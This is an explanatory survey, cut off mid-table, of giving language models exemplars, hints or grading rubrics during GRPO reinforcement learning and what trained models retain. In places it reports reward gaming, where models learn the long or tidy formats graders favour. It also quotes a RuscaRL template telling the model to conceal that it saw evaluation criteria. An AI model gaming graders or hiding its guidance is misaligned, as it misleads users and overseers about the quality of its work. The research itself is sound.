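# Giving a language model examples, hints or grading rubrics during reinforcement learning, and what the trained model keeps

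## Why hard prompts teach a model nothing, and how guidance changes that

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, especially for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The model answers the same question several times, the program checks each answer, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy, but the model learns only from its own answers, so it learns nothing from a question it never gets right.

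Much research since 2025 has tried to get around this problem by adding a worked example, a hint, or the grader's criteria to the prompt during training. The model no longer gets this help after training, and what it retains without it is an open question.

### Scoring answers against one another

The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt. A complete answer sampled from the policy is called a rollout. Each rollout receives a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, however close the answer is.

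*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm on which much of the work on guidance builds, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G rollouts and turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score as the estimate, so it doesn't need a second network.

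Suppose G is 8 and two rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one rollout is correct, the advantages are about +2.65 and −0.38, so each correct rollout is reinforced more strongly when successes are rarer.

Now suppose all eight rollouts fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and the top of the fraction is 0 for every rollout. (The standard deviation is also 0, which is why implementations add a small constant to the bottom.) In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate that the resulting update is zero too. They point out that the model has most to learn from problems just past the limit of its ability, which are also the most likely to produce all-fail groups. A group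 in which all eight succeed gives no signal either, though less is lost.

The training objective in *DeepSeekMath* also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, whatever the advantages are. A group in which every attempt fails can therefore still change the model's weights a little, though not because of the reward. Some papers, including *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), remove this penalty, and then such a group contributes nothing to the update.

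### How often a group is mixed

GRPO therefore needs groups that contain both successes and failures. If p is the chance that any one rollout is correct, the probability of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where the two subtracted terms are the chance that all G rollouts succeed and the chance that all of them fail. With G = 8 and p = 0.01 this comes to about 7.7%, so the prompt yields a usable group roughly once in thirteen visits. At p = 0.001 it is once in about 125 visits, and many training runs never visit a prompt that often. If guidance lifts p to 0.3, the probability jumps to about 94%.

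The help doesn't need to make the question easy, and it shouldn't. The probability that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers is highest when the model's success rate, p, is 0.5, and it falls symmetrically on either side. If a hint raises p to 0.99, the probability is only 7.7%, the same as at p = 0.01, because nearly every group is all correct.

Liao and colleagues call the stall a "finite-sample pathology". The model's true average reward does depend on its weights, even on a very hard prompt, and a large enough group would reveal which way to move them. Eight samples usually won't. They also counted the prompts for which a whole training run never produced a single correct rollout:

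| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9% | 29.8% | 21.8% |
| GRPO | 40.2% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| GRPO with hints on failed prompts | 30.0% | 8.2% | 1.0% |

On similar competition math problems, the waste is large for the weakest model and almost zero for the strongest. All-fail groups depend on both the model and the prompt, so a stronger model would need harder questions before it ran into them. The last row appears to count a prompt as solved even when the model saw a hint, so the drop from 40.2% to 30.0% measures how much training signal was recovered, not what the model can do without hints.

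Prompts also stop providing a learning signal when they become too easy as training goes on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, recommends logging the share of groups whose answers all get the same reward from the first step, because learning can stop while other metrics still look healthy. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) tracks the same share on a different task, product-style recommendation. Supplying the first part of the target answer on hard cases brought that share down to about 0.12 and 0.17 by the end of training.

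### Remedies that leave the prompt alone

Guidance is one answer to this problem, but not the most common. *DAPO* (2025) proposes sampling more prompts than the batch needs, discarding every group of answers that is all right or all wrong, and continuing until the batch is full. This makes each update more informative, and in the paper's experiments, training reached the same performance sooner. But the model still learns nothing from the hard prompts, because they are discarded. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this objection and argues that the filter confines training to a narrow band of medium-difficulty questions. It proposes spending more rollouts on harder prompts instead.

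That works as long as p is not too small. At p = 0.01, a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 230 rollouts, which is a lot of compute but conceivable. At p = 0.001, it takes about 2,300. For some questions, no realistic number seems to be enough. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 attempts at each of 60 problems from a hard American school mathematics competition, and report that once the sample is large enough, further sampling rarely turns up new correct solutions. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. When they trained the models on a few solutions from a teacher before reinforcement learning, the share rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. The help came through extra training rather than the prompt,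 so this isn't evidence for hints themselves, but it does suggest that outside information can help models solve problems that resampling cannot.

Changing the reward can also help. *RLVP* (2026) describes four attempts to fix a bug that all fail the hidden test. They all get the same reward when only the outcome is scored. If the reward also adds points for running the tests and subtracts points for destructive commands, the attempts get different scores, so GRPO has something to compare. Pass/fail scoring thus causes the total loss of signal. Partial credit reduces that loss, but it can only rank what the model has tried.

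### An exemplar, a hint and a rubric for one question

Guidance is text added to the prompt during training only. Take a question that a user might send: *A shop cuts a price by 20% and later raises the new price by 20%. Is the price back where it started? Explain.* That text with nothing added is the natural prompt. (Current models need no help with it; it has the merit of being short.)

An exemplar is a solved example of another problem, placed before the question, such as: *A town of 1,000 people grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10%. 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100, and 1,100 × 0.9 = 990. The town ends up 1% smaller.* The model can use the same method on the shop problem, but it may also copy the example's clipped sentences and lack of explanation.

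A hint is partial information about the question, such as *The second percentage applies to the reduced price.* Hints vary widely in how much of the solution they reveal. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) contrast "try factoring the left-hand side", a strategy the model could have found for itself, with a hint that gives the factors.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading answers to one prompt. For the shop it might be:

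- States that the final price is 4% below the original (+5)
- Explains that the two percentages apply to different amounts (+3)
- Works through an example price (+1)
- Claims that the two changes cancel out (−4)

A grader, usually another language model, decides yes or no on each line of the rubric. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) add up the points earned and divide by the total of the positive points, here 9. An answer scores 6/9, or 0.67, if it gets the 4% right and works an example but never explains why. An answer scores −3/9 if it works an example but still concludes that the changes cancel. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) phrase the pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation") and divide the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. They note that the ordinary right-or-wrong reward is the special case of a rubric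 with one line.

### The rubric as text and the rubric as standard

A rubric can be used in two places during training, the grader's prompt and the model's prompt. Gunjal and colleagues put it only in the grader's prompt. The model is given just the question, so it learns about the criteria only through its scores. Zhou and colleagues also use the rubric as guidance. During sampling, they include some of the scoring criteria in the model's prompt, and they include fewer as training proceeds.

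Using the rubric for grading determines which of eight answers scores highest, while putting it in the prompt changes the answers the model produces. The change in answers matters because grading with a rubric still leaves a milder form of the all-fail problem. Rubric scores seldom tie exactly, so when all eight answers are mediocre, GRPO reinforces the best of them. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the model can't learn what it can't find by exploring.

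Using the same rubric to guide the model and to score its answers also makes it hard to tell what caused a change in behavior. If the trained model works through an example price in every answer, it may have picked up the habit from reading the third criterion or from being rewarded for meeting it. Finding out which requires a second training run in which the rubric is used for scoring but never shown to the model.

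### Trained under one prompt, used under another

With all of this help, the model produces its successful answers when given the question plus guidance, but its users will send only the question. The model's distribution over answers differs between these two prompts, and nothing in GRPO guarantees that an improvement on one carries over to the other. Researchers even disagree about which prompt to compute the update under, since the answer was sampled under one and the improvement is wanted under the other. Xia and colleagues argue that earlier work on hints mostly valued a hint for turning an all-fail group into a mixed one, which it can do without improving the model's unaided performance.

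The model may gain the skill, because the guidance leads it to reasoning that was already possible but rare under the natural prompt, and reinforcing that reasoning makes it more common there too. When Liao and colleagues tested their models without hints, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 points higher than with plain GRPO for the three models in the table. These gains are modest, and every method's score comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

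The model may instead come to depend on the help. If the hint takes the decisive step, training reinforces only the ability to finish from there. Scores rise during training because the hint is present. *Teach to Learn* (2026) reports something like this in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The updates from hinted and unhinted attempts often pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so a step that improved one did little for the other. When the model received several hints for each failed question, its performance on the original, unhinted questions improved faster at first but then declined. With one hint per question, it improved more slowly but kept improving.

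The model may also pick up habits that nobody meant to teach and that accuracy scores would not measure. A model trained with the town exemplar might answer the shop question correctly but always in three clipped sentences, even after training ends. One trained on the rubric might give a worked figure when the user wanted a yes or no, and if the grader favors long or tidily formatted answers, the model can learn to produce those too. The plainest case is leakage, where the model refers to guidance that the reader cannot see, such as by writing "as the hint suggests" to someone who gave no hint.

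A single run can produce more than one of these results. For instance, a model can become more skilled and also adopt the exemplar's layout. Inheritance means any change, welcome or unwelcome, that the guidance caused in the model's answers to natural prompts. Reinforcement learning changes a model's style and accuracy even without guidance, so establishing inheritance requires a comparison with a model trained on the same prompts and reward but without the guidance.

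## Choosing exemplars and hints, and deciding which prompts get them

Researchers have tried guidance ranging from a solved problem on an unrelated topic to a hint written in response to a particular wrong answer. So far, the wording of a hint has mattered less than how often the model gets one. In the experiments below, hints hurt performance most when the model got them on every question, whether or not it needed them.

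### A solved problem from somewhere else

The cheapest guidance is an exemplar from a published collection, because nobody has to write anything about the question itself. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, built a training method on this idea and named it In-Context Steered Policy Optimization, or ICPO. Their exemplars come from the training set of MATH, which has 7,500 mathematics problems with written solutions. The model practises on a different and harder set of about 45,000 problems. For each of these, one training step goes like this:

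1. The model writes eight rollouts from the natural prompt, and a program scores each one 1 or 0.
2. The program picks a MATH problem at random and puts it, with its solution, before the question. The model writes a ninth rollout.
3. If the ninth rollout is wrong, the program throws it away and the group stays as it was. If it is correct, it takes the place of one of the eight natural rollouts, again picked at random.
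4. GRPO computes advantages over the final group of eight and updates the model.

If all eight natural rollouts failed and the ninth succeeded, the swap gives the group one success for GRPO to reinforce. The swap also happens when the natural rollouts went well, and it can remove a correct one by chance.

In ICPO, the model writes the ninth answer itself, whereas LUFFY, a method by Yan and colleagues (2025), puts a finished solution from a much stronger model into the group. When Liao and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with LUFFY, the model averaged 14.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 21.9 after plain GRPO and 17.8 before any training. They attribute this low score to a mismatch between the imported solutions and the way the smaller model writes. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, Huang and colleagues report that LUFFY scored lower than ICPO on mathematics (50.1 to 53.2) but higher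 outside mathematics (57.8 to 51.6).

ICPO's main results come from two sizes of Qwen3. Every score in the table is for the trained model on natural prompts. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, and the other column averages three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

| | Qwen3-1.7B, math | Qwen3-1.7B, other | Qwen3-8B, math | Qwen3-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.7 | 54.3 | 48.4 | 67.4 |
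| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 48.4 | 59.0 | 63.5 | 72.9 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 50.7 | 58.2 | 64.3 | 73.9 |
| GRPO trained on MATH instead | 49.6 | 59.0 | 64.6 | 71.1 |
| ICPO | 52.5 | 57.1 | 65.7 | 74.3 |
| ICPO with a bonus | 51.4 | 59.7 | 65.0 | 75.3 |

ICPO has the best mathematics average for both models, but doubling the number of natural rollouts achieves 2.3 of the 4.1 points that ICPO adds for the smaller model. Huang and colleagues call the 2.3-point gain marginal, which seems to understate it. The better argument for ICPO is that it needs nine rollouts per question instead of sixteen.

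The simpler remedies sometimes beat ICPO on single benchmarks. With the 8B model, sixteen rollouts scored higher than ICPO on MATH-500 (93.0 to 92.0) and on Minerva, a set of science problems (52.9 to 51.1). Training directly on the exemplar problems, which are easier, scored higher on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition (58.3 to 55.2). But training on easier problems can also give worse results. When Huang and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of the model not yet trained to follow instructions, training on the easier MATH problems gave an average of 44.5, compared with 49.0 for GRPO on the harder problems and 51.0 for ICPO.

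Outside mathematics, the small model scored 1.9 points lower with ICPO than with GRPO. The gap comes from one test of graduate-level science questions, GPQA-Diamond, where the model scored 27.8 with ICPO and 34.3 with GRPO.

The last row of the table adds a bonus to the reward of a correct guided rollout. The bonus starts at one point and shrinks to zero by the end of training. Suppose that early in training, all eight answers in the final group are correct and one of them is guided. The guided answer scores 2 and the others score 1, so GRPO makes the guided answer more likely and the seven correct natural answers less likely. If the exemplar has changed the layout or tone of the guided answer, the model learns to prefer that layout or tone even though it didn't make the answer more correct.

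### The choice of exemplar hardly matters

Huang and colleagues found little sign that relevant exemplars work better than irrelevant ones, as would be expected if exemplars worked by teaching a method. When they replaced the MATH exemplars with problems solved by writing short programs, the small model's average over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.8 to 51.5, still well above GRPO's 48.4. The 8B model's average fell from 65.8 to 65.1, compared with 63.8 for GRPO.

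They also tried matching exemplars to questions by difficulty, length and subject. Hard exemplars, short exemplars and exemplars drawn at random from a pool of 32 did about equally well, and all three beat GRPO. Matching by subject did less well than these three. They settled on random choice because it takes no extra work.

The size of the exemplar pool had more effect. Drawing from only ten exemplars in each batch made early training steadier, but drawing from all 7,500 gave better results later and let the model solve more of the training questions it had previously failed.

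So the benefit may come from variety. An unrelated problem at the top of the prompt leads the model to start its answers differently than usual, and a few of the resulting answers are both unusual and right. A preliminary test supports this, since one exemplar turned more wrong answers into right ones than doubling the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

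Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that guidance helps mainly when every rollout in a group fails. On a set of easy problems, GRPO alone averaged 47.9. Using exemplars only on prompts where every natural rollout had failed raised this to just 48.1. Using them only on prompts that the model sometimes solved raised it to 49.2, and using them on all prompts raised it to 49.8. Most of the gain therefore came from prompts that already gave GRPO a signal, although Huang and colleagues present it as a benefit for both kinds of prompt. All-fail groups were presumably rare on such easy problems, so the result might be different on hard ones.

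The filter in step 3 also helps. Keeping incorrect guided rollouts in the group lowered the average by 1.2 points for the small model and 0.8 for the large one.

### Suggesting a step or taking it

How much the guidance reveals matters more for a hint than for an exemplar. Xia and colleagues contrast suggesting a strategy with giving the factors, using the expression x² − 5x + 6. The simplest problem that contains this expression is solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0.

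The first hint is to try factoring the left-hand side. The model still has to find two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to 5 (2 and 3), write the equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, and conclude that x is 2 or 3. If the answer is correct, GRPO makes all of these steps more likely, including the search for the two numbers.

The second hint states that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3). The model copies the factors and reads off the roots. It earns the same reward of 1, but the hard part, factoring, was already done in the prompt. GRPO therefore reinforces reading roots from a factored equation. When a user sends the equation without the hint, the model has to factor it, which it never practised.

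Xia and colleagues measure the difference with hint reliance, which is how much more probable a correct answer is with the hint than without it. They prove that when reliance is low, success with the hint guarantees at least a certain rate of success without it.

The first hint also has a drawback, because telling a model to factor doesn't help if it can't factor, and every answer in its group may still be wrong. The second hint will almost always produce correct answers. A trainer who judges hints only by whether they break up all-fail groups will therefore drift toward hints that do the model's work for it.

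### Hints written in advance

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write all the hints before training. GPT-4o received each problem with a reference solution and wrote three to five hints, starting with a general principle and becoming more direct. The researchers told it not to include any calculation or formula that would replace the student's own reasoning.

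The spirit of that rule is hard to follow. One problem asks for the value of (a¹² − 4096)/(64a⁶) when a²/4 − 4/a² = 3. The third hint suggests substituting x = a²/4. The condition then becomes x − 1/x = 3, and the expression becomes x³ − 1/x³, which equals 3³ + 3 × 3 = 36. The hint contains no calculation, but it gives away the substitution, and finding that is most of the difficulty.

The training algorithm, Guide-GRPO, first samples rollouts without hints. If at least one is correct, it proceeds as in standard GRPO. If all of them fail, it samples the same number again with the hints in the prompt and puts both sets in one group, so it compares the hinted successes with the unhinted failures. Liao and colleagues object to this kind of mixing because the group average then combines scores from two different prompts.

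Nath and colleagues tested the trained models without hints on seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.4 before training, 49.3 after GRPO and 51.0 after Guide-GRPO. A version of GRPO that discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, as *DAPO* proposes, reached 47.9. When they allowed longer answers, Guide-GRPO's advantage over GRPO almost vanished for the 7B model (49.6 to 49.3) but was larger for a 32B model (56.3 to 52.9).

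Very small tests strongly affect these averages. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems but counts as much as a benchmark with over a thousand. With longer answers, the 7B model scored 10 points lower on the AIME with Guide-GRPO than with GRPO, while the 32B model scored almost 13 points higher. The AIME result accounts for more than half of Guide-GRPO's average advantage on the 32B model. Pooling the questions from all seven benchmarks gives steadier gains of 1.3 points for the 7B model and 1.9 for the 32B.

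### Hints that change with the model

A hint written before training can become useless as the model improves. To avoid this, Liao and colleagues' method, SAGE, has the model write its own hints during training. The model reads the reference solution and produces hints at three strengths.

One of their examples is to find every number base b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. The weakest hint is to rewrite the numerals as ordinary expressions in b. The middle hint is to combine the two expressions so that b cancels. The strongest hint gives both expressions and the subtraction, 9b + 7 − 9(b + 7). The model still has to derive that b + 7 must divide 56 and list the divisors.

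SAGE first samples a group of rollouts with no hint. If they all fail, it samples a new group with the weakest hint, then the middle one, then the strongest, stopping as soon as any rollout is correct. All the rollouts in the final group share the same prompt, which avoids the mixing that Liao and colleagues criticize.

They also measured how much the strength matters. They took 4,500 problems that Qwen3-4B had never solved during an earlier training run, gave every problem the same strength of hint throughout, and sampled 32 rollouts per problem. The scores are averages on the same six mathematics benchmarks, without hints:

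| | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints by GPT-5 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| Own hints, written before training | 55.6 | 54.9 | 57.0 |
| Own hints, rewritten during training | 56.7 | 56.4 | 57.1 |

The model scored 53.3 before training and 54.1 after training on these problems with no hint. Any hint was better than none, and the three strengths differed by about two points at most. After twice as much training with the middle strength, the model's own fresh hints pulled ahead of GPT-5's, 58.3 to 56.5. Raising the strength only when needed gave the highest score, 59.2.

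Xia and colleagues train a second model to write the hints in their method, HiLL (Hint Learning for Reinforcement Learning). When a group fails, the hint writer receives the question, the reference solution and one of the failed rollouts, so that it can respond to the actual mistake. It writes four hints. The learner makes eight attempts with each, and the best-scoring hinted group replaces the failed one.

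HiLL first scores a hint by how likely a group of answers is to include both correct and incorrect ones, given the success rate with that hint. It then lowers the score if the correct answers rely heavily on the hint. HiLL also uses GRPO to train the hint writer on these scores. Hints that break the format or give away the final answer receive a small penalty.

The discount for reliance changes the hints that the hint writer produces. One question asks for the path of the point where two moving lines cross. With the discount, an 18-word hint suggested writing the point in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter, and about one attempt in eight succeeded. Without the discount, a 108-word hint defined the coordinates and specified which equations to write, and three in eight succeeded. By the formula for mixed groups, a success rate of one in eight gives a usable group about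 66% of the time, and three in eight about 98%. HiLL accepts the weaker hint because the successes it produces rely less on the hint.

In the second published example, HiLL's hint nearly gives away the answer, though Xia and colleagues present it as conceptual. The question asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and adds that the result is "just above 25", when the diagonal is exactly 25. The example also points to a possible weakness in how HiLL measures hint reliance. It averages reliance over every token of the answer, so a hint that influences only the final number can get a low reliance score in a long solution.

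The next table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. It includes Scaf-GRPO (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Liao and colleagues ran with hints from GPT-5.2, and SAGE-Light, a version of SAGE that uses less compute. Xia and colleagues trained on the same 15,000 problems and took the scores for the other methods from Liao and colleagues' paper.

| | Mathematics | Other subjects | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
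| GRPO | 41.1 | 47.4 | 1.0× |
| Scaf-GRPO | 41.0 | 47.5 | 1.5× |
| SAGE-Light | 41.9 | 47.7 | 1.2× |
| SAGE | 42.3 | 48.6 | 2.3× |
| HiLL without the discount | 42.7 | 49.2 | not given |
| HiLL | 44.2 | 51.0 | 2.6× |

On Llama-3.2-3B, the mathematics averages were 21.9 for GRPO, 23.9 for SAGE and 24.6 for HiLL. The discount for reliance added 1.5 points on Qwen and 0.9 on Llama, which is the most direct evidence here that a hint's content affects what the model keeps.

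Using a stronger model, GPT-5.2, to write the hints gave Scaf-GRPO no advantage. It matched GRPO on Qwen and did slightly worse on Llama, although Xia and colleagues list it in their text among the methods that improve on GRPO. Liao and colleagues found that its answers varied less than those of any other method, and suspect that GPT-5.2's hints revealed too much.

### When to step in

Guide-GRPO, SAGE and HiLL give hints only when every natural rollout has failed. Nath and colleagues compared this rule with two looser ones on the 7B model. Waiting for complete failure gave an average of 51.0, and giving hints whenever fewer than a quarter of the rollouts were correct gave about the same, 50.5. Giving hints every time gave 41.0, 8 points worse than GRPO with no hints and only 2.5 better than the untrained model. Their explanation is that a model given constant help never develops its own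 reasoning.

ICPO seems to contradict this, since it tries an exemplar on every prompt and performs better as a result. The most likely reason is that ICPO guides at most one rollout in each group, so the model still does nearly all its practice on prompts without guidance. An exemplar also contains no information about the question, so it cannot supply the key step in solving it. The two experiments differ in model, data and type of guidance, and no one has yet settled the matter by varying only the share of guided rollouts.

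Giving hints only when every attempt fails is a noisy rule if the group is small. A model that solves a question one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Many questions therefore get hints when the model would have learned from them through GRPO without hints on a later visit.

SAGE-Light raises a question's hint strength by one level if the model's success rate on that question was below 35% in the previous pass through the data. This avoids the repeated sampling and cuts training time roughly in half compared with SAGE. However, SAGE-Light reacts more slowly, and it scored lower than SAGE on all three models that Liao and colleagues tested. It also never lowers the hint strength, so a question that once received a strong hint keeps it for the rest of training, even if the model could now answer without one. SAGE starts from no hint each time it revisits a question,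 so it uses fewer hints as the model improves.

### When more attempts would do as well

Hints use computation that could have gone into more attempts without them. For each failed question, HiLL makes up to 32 extra attempts, eight with each of four hints. If the model made those 32 attempts on the natural prompt instead, it would have an 81% chance of finding at least one correct answer to a question that it solves once in 20 tries, but only a 28% chance for one that it solves once in 100.

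Neither Xia and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues compare their main results with a GRPO run that used the same total computation. This comparison matters most when groups fail often, because that is when HiLL adds the most computation. On Llama-3.2-3B, where groups do fail often, each HiLL step takes 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step.

SAGE-Light comes closest to justifying its extra training time, taking 1.2 times as long as GRPO. On mathematics, it beat GRPO by 1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.2 for Qwen3-4B. Plain GRPO had left Qwen3-4B with almost no unsolved training questions, so there were few that hints could help with.

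On the hardest questions, however, hints made a difference that extra sampling cannot explain. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with and without hints on the 4,500 problems it had never solved, sampling 32 rollouts per problem in both cases. Without hints, the model's benchmark scores fell as training went on. Liao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the few problems the model did solve supplied the entire reward signal.

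## Showing the model its own grading rubric

Many requests don't have a single right answer that a hint could point toward. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, one user feels sick every few hours, throws up whenever they try to eat, and wants to know how to stop it right now. No program can check a reply to that message, but a grader with a rubric can. Developers can then add the same rubric to the prompt during training without writing anything new.

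Zhou and colleagues print the rubric for this message. In shortened form, its ten criteria are:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Treats nausea with no food or drink kept down as an emergency | +9 |
| Recommends emergency services or a hospital immediately | +8 |
| Suggests finding out about fever, medication, pregnancy and so on | +7 |
| Outlines several possible causes | +6 |
| Contains no factual errors | +5 |
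| Answers the question directly, without false certainty | +5 |
| Seeks more context to reduce uncertainty | +5 |
| Fails to hedge about the causes | −8 |
| Recommends emergency services without first seeking context | −6 |
| Suggests food to someone who can't keep any down | −3 |

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reply earned points for outlining possible causes (6), mentioning emergency services (8) and making no factual errors (5). It lost 6 points for recommending emergency services without asking for context, apparently because of the same sentence that earned the 8. Its total was 13 of a possible 45 points, or 0.29. After training, the model's reply met all seven positive criteria, avoided all three pitfalls and scored 1.00. That reply had headings and a list of ten danger signs.

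### A different share for each rollout

Zhou and colleagues trained that model with RuscaRL, short for Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning. In a group of G rollouts, the prompt for rollout number i includes this share of the criteria, rounded to a whole number and picked at random:

(G − i) / (G − 1)

For a group of eight and the ten criteria above, the shares come to:

| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
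|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1 | 6/7 | 5/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| Criteria in the prompt | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

These shares apply early in training, and a schedule then shrinks them all toward zero. The grader scores all eight answers against all ten criteria, including those the model didn't see.

RuscaRL shows each of the eight rollouts in a group a different share of the rubric, so an answer written with ten criteria in view competes with one written with none. The helped answers will usually score higher, so GRPO makes them more likely and the unhelped ones less likely, as if the model had written every answer in reply to the natural prompt. Liao and colleagues objected to mixing hinted and unhinted answers in one group, but RuscaRL does so deliberately to make the answers differ. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, giving the rollouts different shares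 worked better than giving all eight the full rubric or none of it.

The prompt template sorts the criteria into things to include and things to avoid. It leaves out the point values, so the model isn't shown that missing an emergency loses more points than missing a possible cause. Its next instruction is to write a "comprehensive and helpful response", which may encourage long answers whatever the criteria are.

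The template ends with an instruction not to mention the criteria. The answer is supposed to seem spontaneous, and "revealing that you have access to evaluation criteria would be considered cheating". This is meant to prevent leakage, but the reward doesn't enforce it, so an answer that referred to "the criteria above" would lose points only if the rubric for that question penalized it.

### Most of the gain comes from the grading

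Zhou and colleagues trained on 4,500 HealthBench conversations and held back 500 for testing, which they call HealthBench-500. Qwen3-32B graded the answers during training, and GPT-4.1 graded them in the test. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HealthBench-500 and three other test sets. LLMEval-Med contains open-ended clinical questions, MedQA is a multiple-choice medical exam, and WritingBench covers practical writing tasks. For WritingBench, they trained separate models on writing prompts.

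| | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med | MedQA | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 | 45.2 |
| Rubric reward alone | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 | 53.7 |
| Whole rubric always in the prompt (MeRF) | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 45.9 |
| RuscaRL | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 56.1 |

RuscaRL raised the HealthBench-500 score by 33.0 points. Using the rubric only for grading, without showing it to the model, raised the score by 28.6 points, so showing the criteria added 4.4. Showing them added 8.8 points on LLMEval-Med, and the gain on HealthBench-500 was also larger for two newer models. Qwen3-4B scored 49.6 with rubric reward alone and 56.5 with RuscaRL, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53.3 and 61.1.

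The choice of grader can matter more than whether the model sees the criteria. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the original grader, Qwen3-32B, with a faster one, RuscaRL's score on HealthBench-500 fell from 56.4 to 48.9, which they call a slight degradation. Training with rubric reward alone had scored higher than that with the original grader. The two graders agreed with human experts about equally often, so a difference in the accuracy of their yes-or-no decisions doesn't obviously explain the drop.

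Training the model to imitate good answers before reinforcement learning also removes most of RuscaRL's advantage. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write answers with the rubric in its prompt and trained the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning with the rubric reward alone then brought the model to 55.5, while RuscaRL brought it to 56.9. For Qwen2.5-7B, the version not trained to follow instructions, RuscaRL scored slightly lower, 35.4 against 36.5. They suggest that imitation and visible criteria both help the model produce good answers early, so combining them adds little.

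MeRF, another group's method, puts the reward's rules in the prompt to motivate the model. In Zhou and colleagues' version, every prompt contains the whole rubric throughout training. The resulting model scored 15.2 points lower on HealthBench-500 than one trained with the rubric reward alone. Constant hints similarly hurt Nath and colleagues' model.

But MeRF did help on some other benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, rubric reward alone lowered the MedQA score from 55.3 to 48.2, while MeRF raised it to 60.3, higher than RuscaRL's 58.2. MeRF also beat rubric reward alone on WritingBench, 43.4 to 40.1. Constant exposure to the rubric clearly hurt performance on HealthBench, but these results don't show that it does so in general.

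### Training on a bad rubric

Zhou and colleagues also trained models on deliberately damaged rubrics. In one version, they reversed the sign of every point value, rewarding bad behavior and penalizing good behavior. The model's score on HealthBench-500, graded with the proper rubrics, fell from 23.4 before training to 4.3 with rubric reward alone and 8.2 with RuscaRL. Its MedQA score barely changed, going from 61.8 to 61.2 and 61.5 respectively.

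The model kept its medical knowledge and took on the rubric's priorities, even though they were backwards. This happened without any criteria in the prompt, so the reward alone can cause it. Showing the criteria still helped when the rubric was less damaged. With half of the criteria missing, RuscaRL scored 48.1, compared with 43.2 for rubric reward alone.

Rubric training in one field can also change how a model answers in others. After RuscaRL training on health conversations only, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 10.6 points higher on WritingBench, almost as much as the 10.9 it gained from training on writing. The health training may have made its answers more thorough or better organized, which graders reward in many kinds of text. The model also scored 3.0 points lower on IFEval, which tests following exact instructions, and 2.3 points lower on a creative writing benchmark. Zhou and colleagues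 don't report the same comparison for a model trained with the rubric reward but not shown the criteria, so these changes can't be attributed to showing the criteria.

### One answer behind a large average

Zhou and colleagues claim that RuscaRL leads the model to answers it could barely have produced before. Their evidence is a novelty ratio, calculated for each answer that the trained model gives to a test question:

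ratio = (probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)^(1 / number of tokens)

A ratio of 2 means that the trained model assigns the answer's tokens, on average, twice the probability that the original model did. Zhou and colleagues treat an answer with a ratio above 2 as difficult for the original model, above 10 as very difficult, and above 100 as nearly impossible.

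| | Mean | Median | Above 2 | Above 10 | Above 100 |
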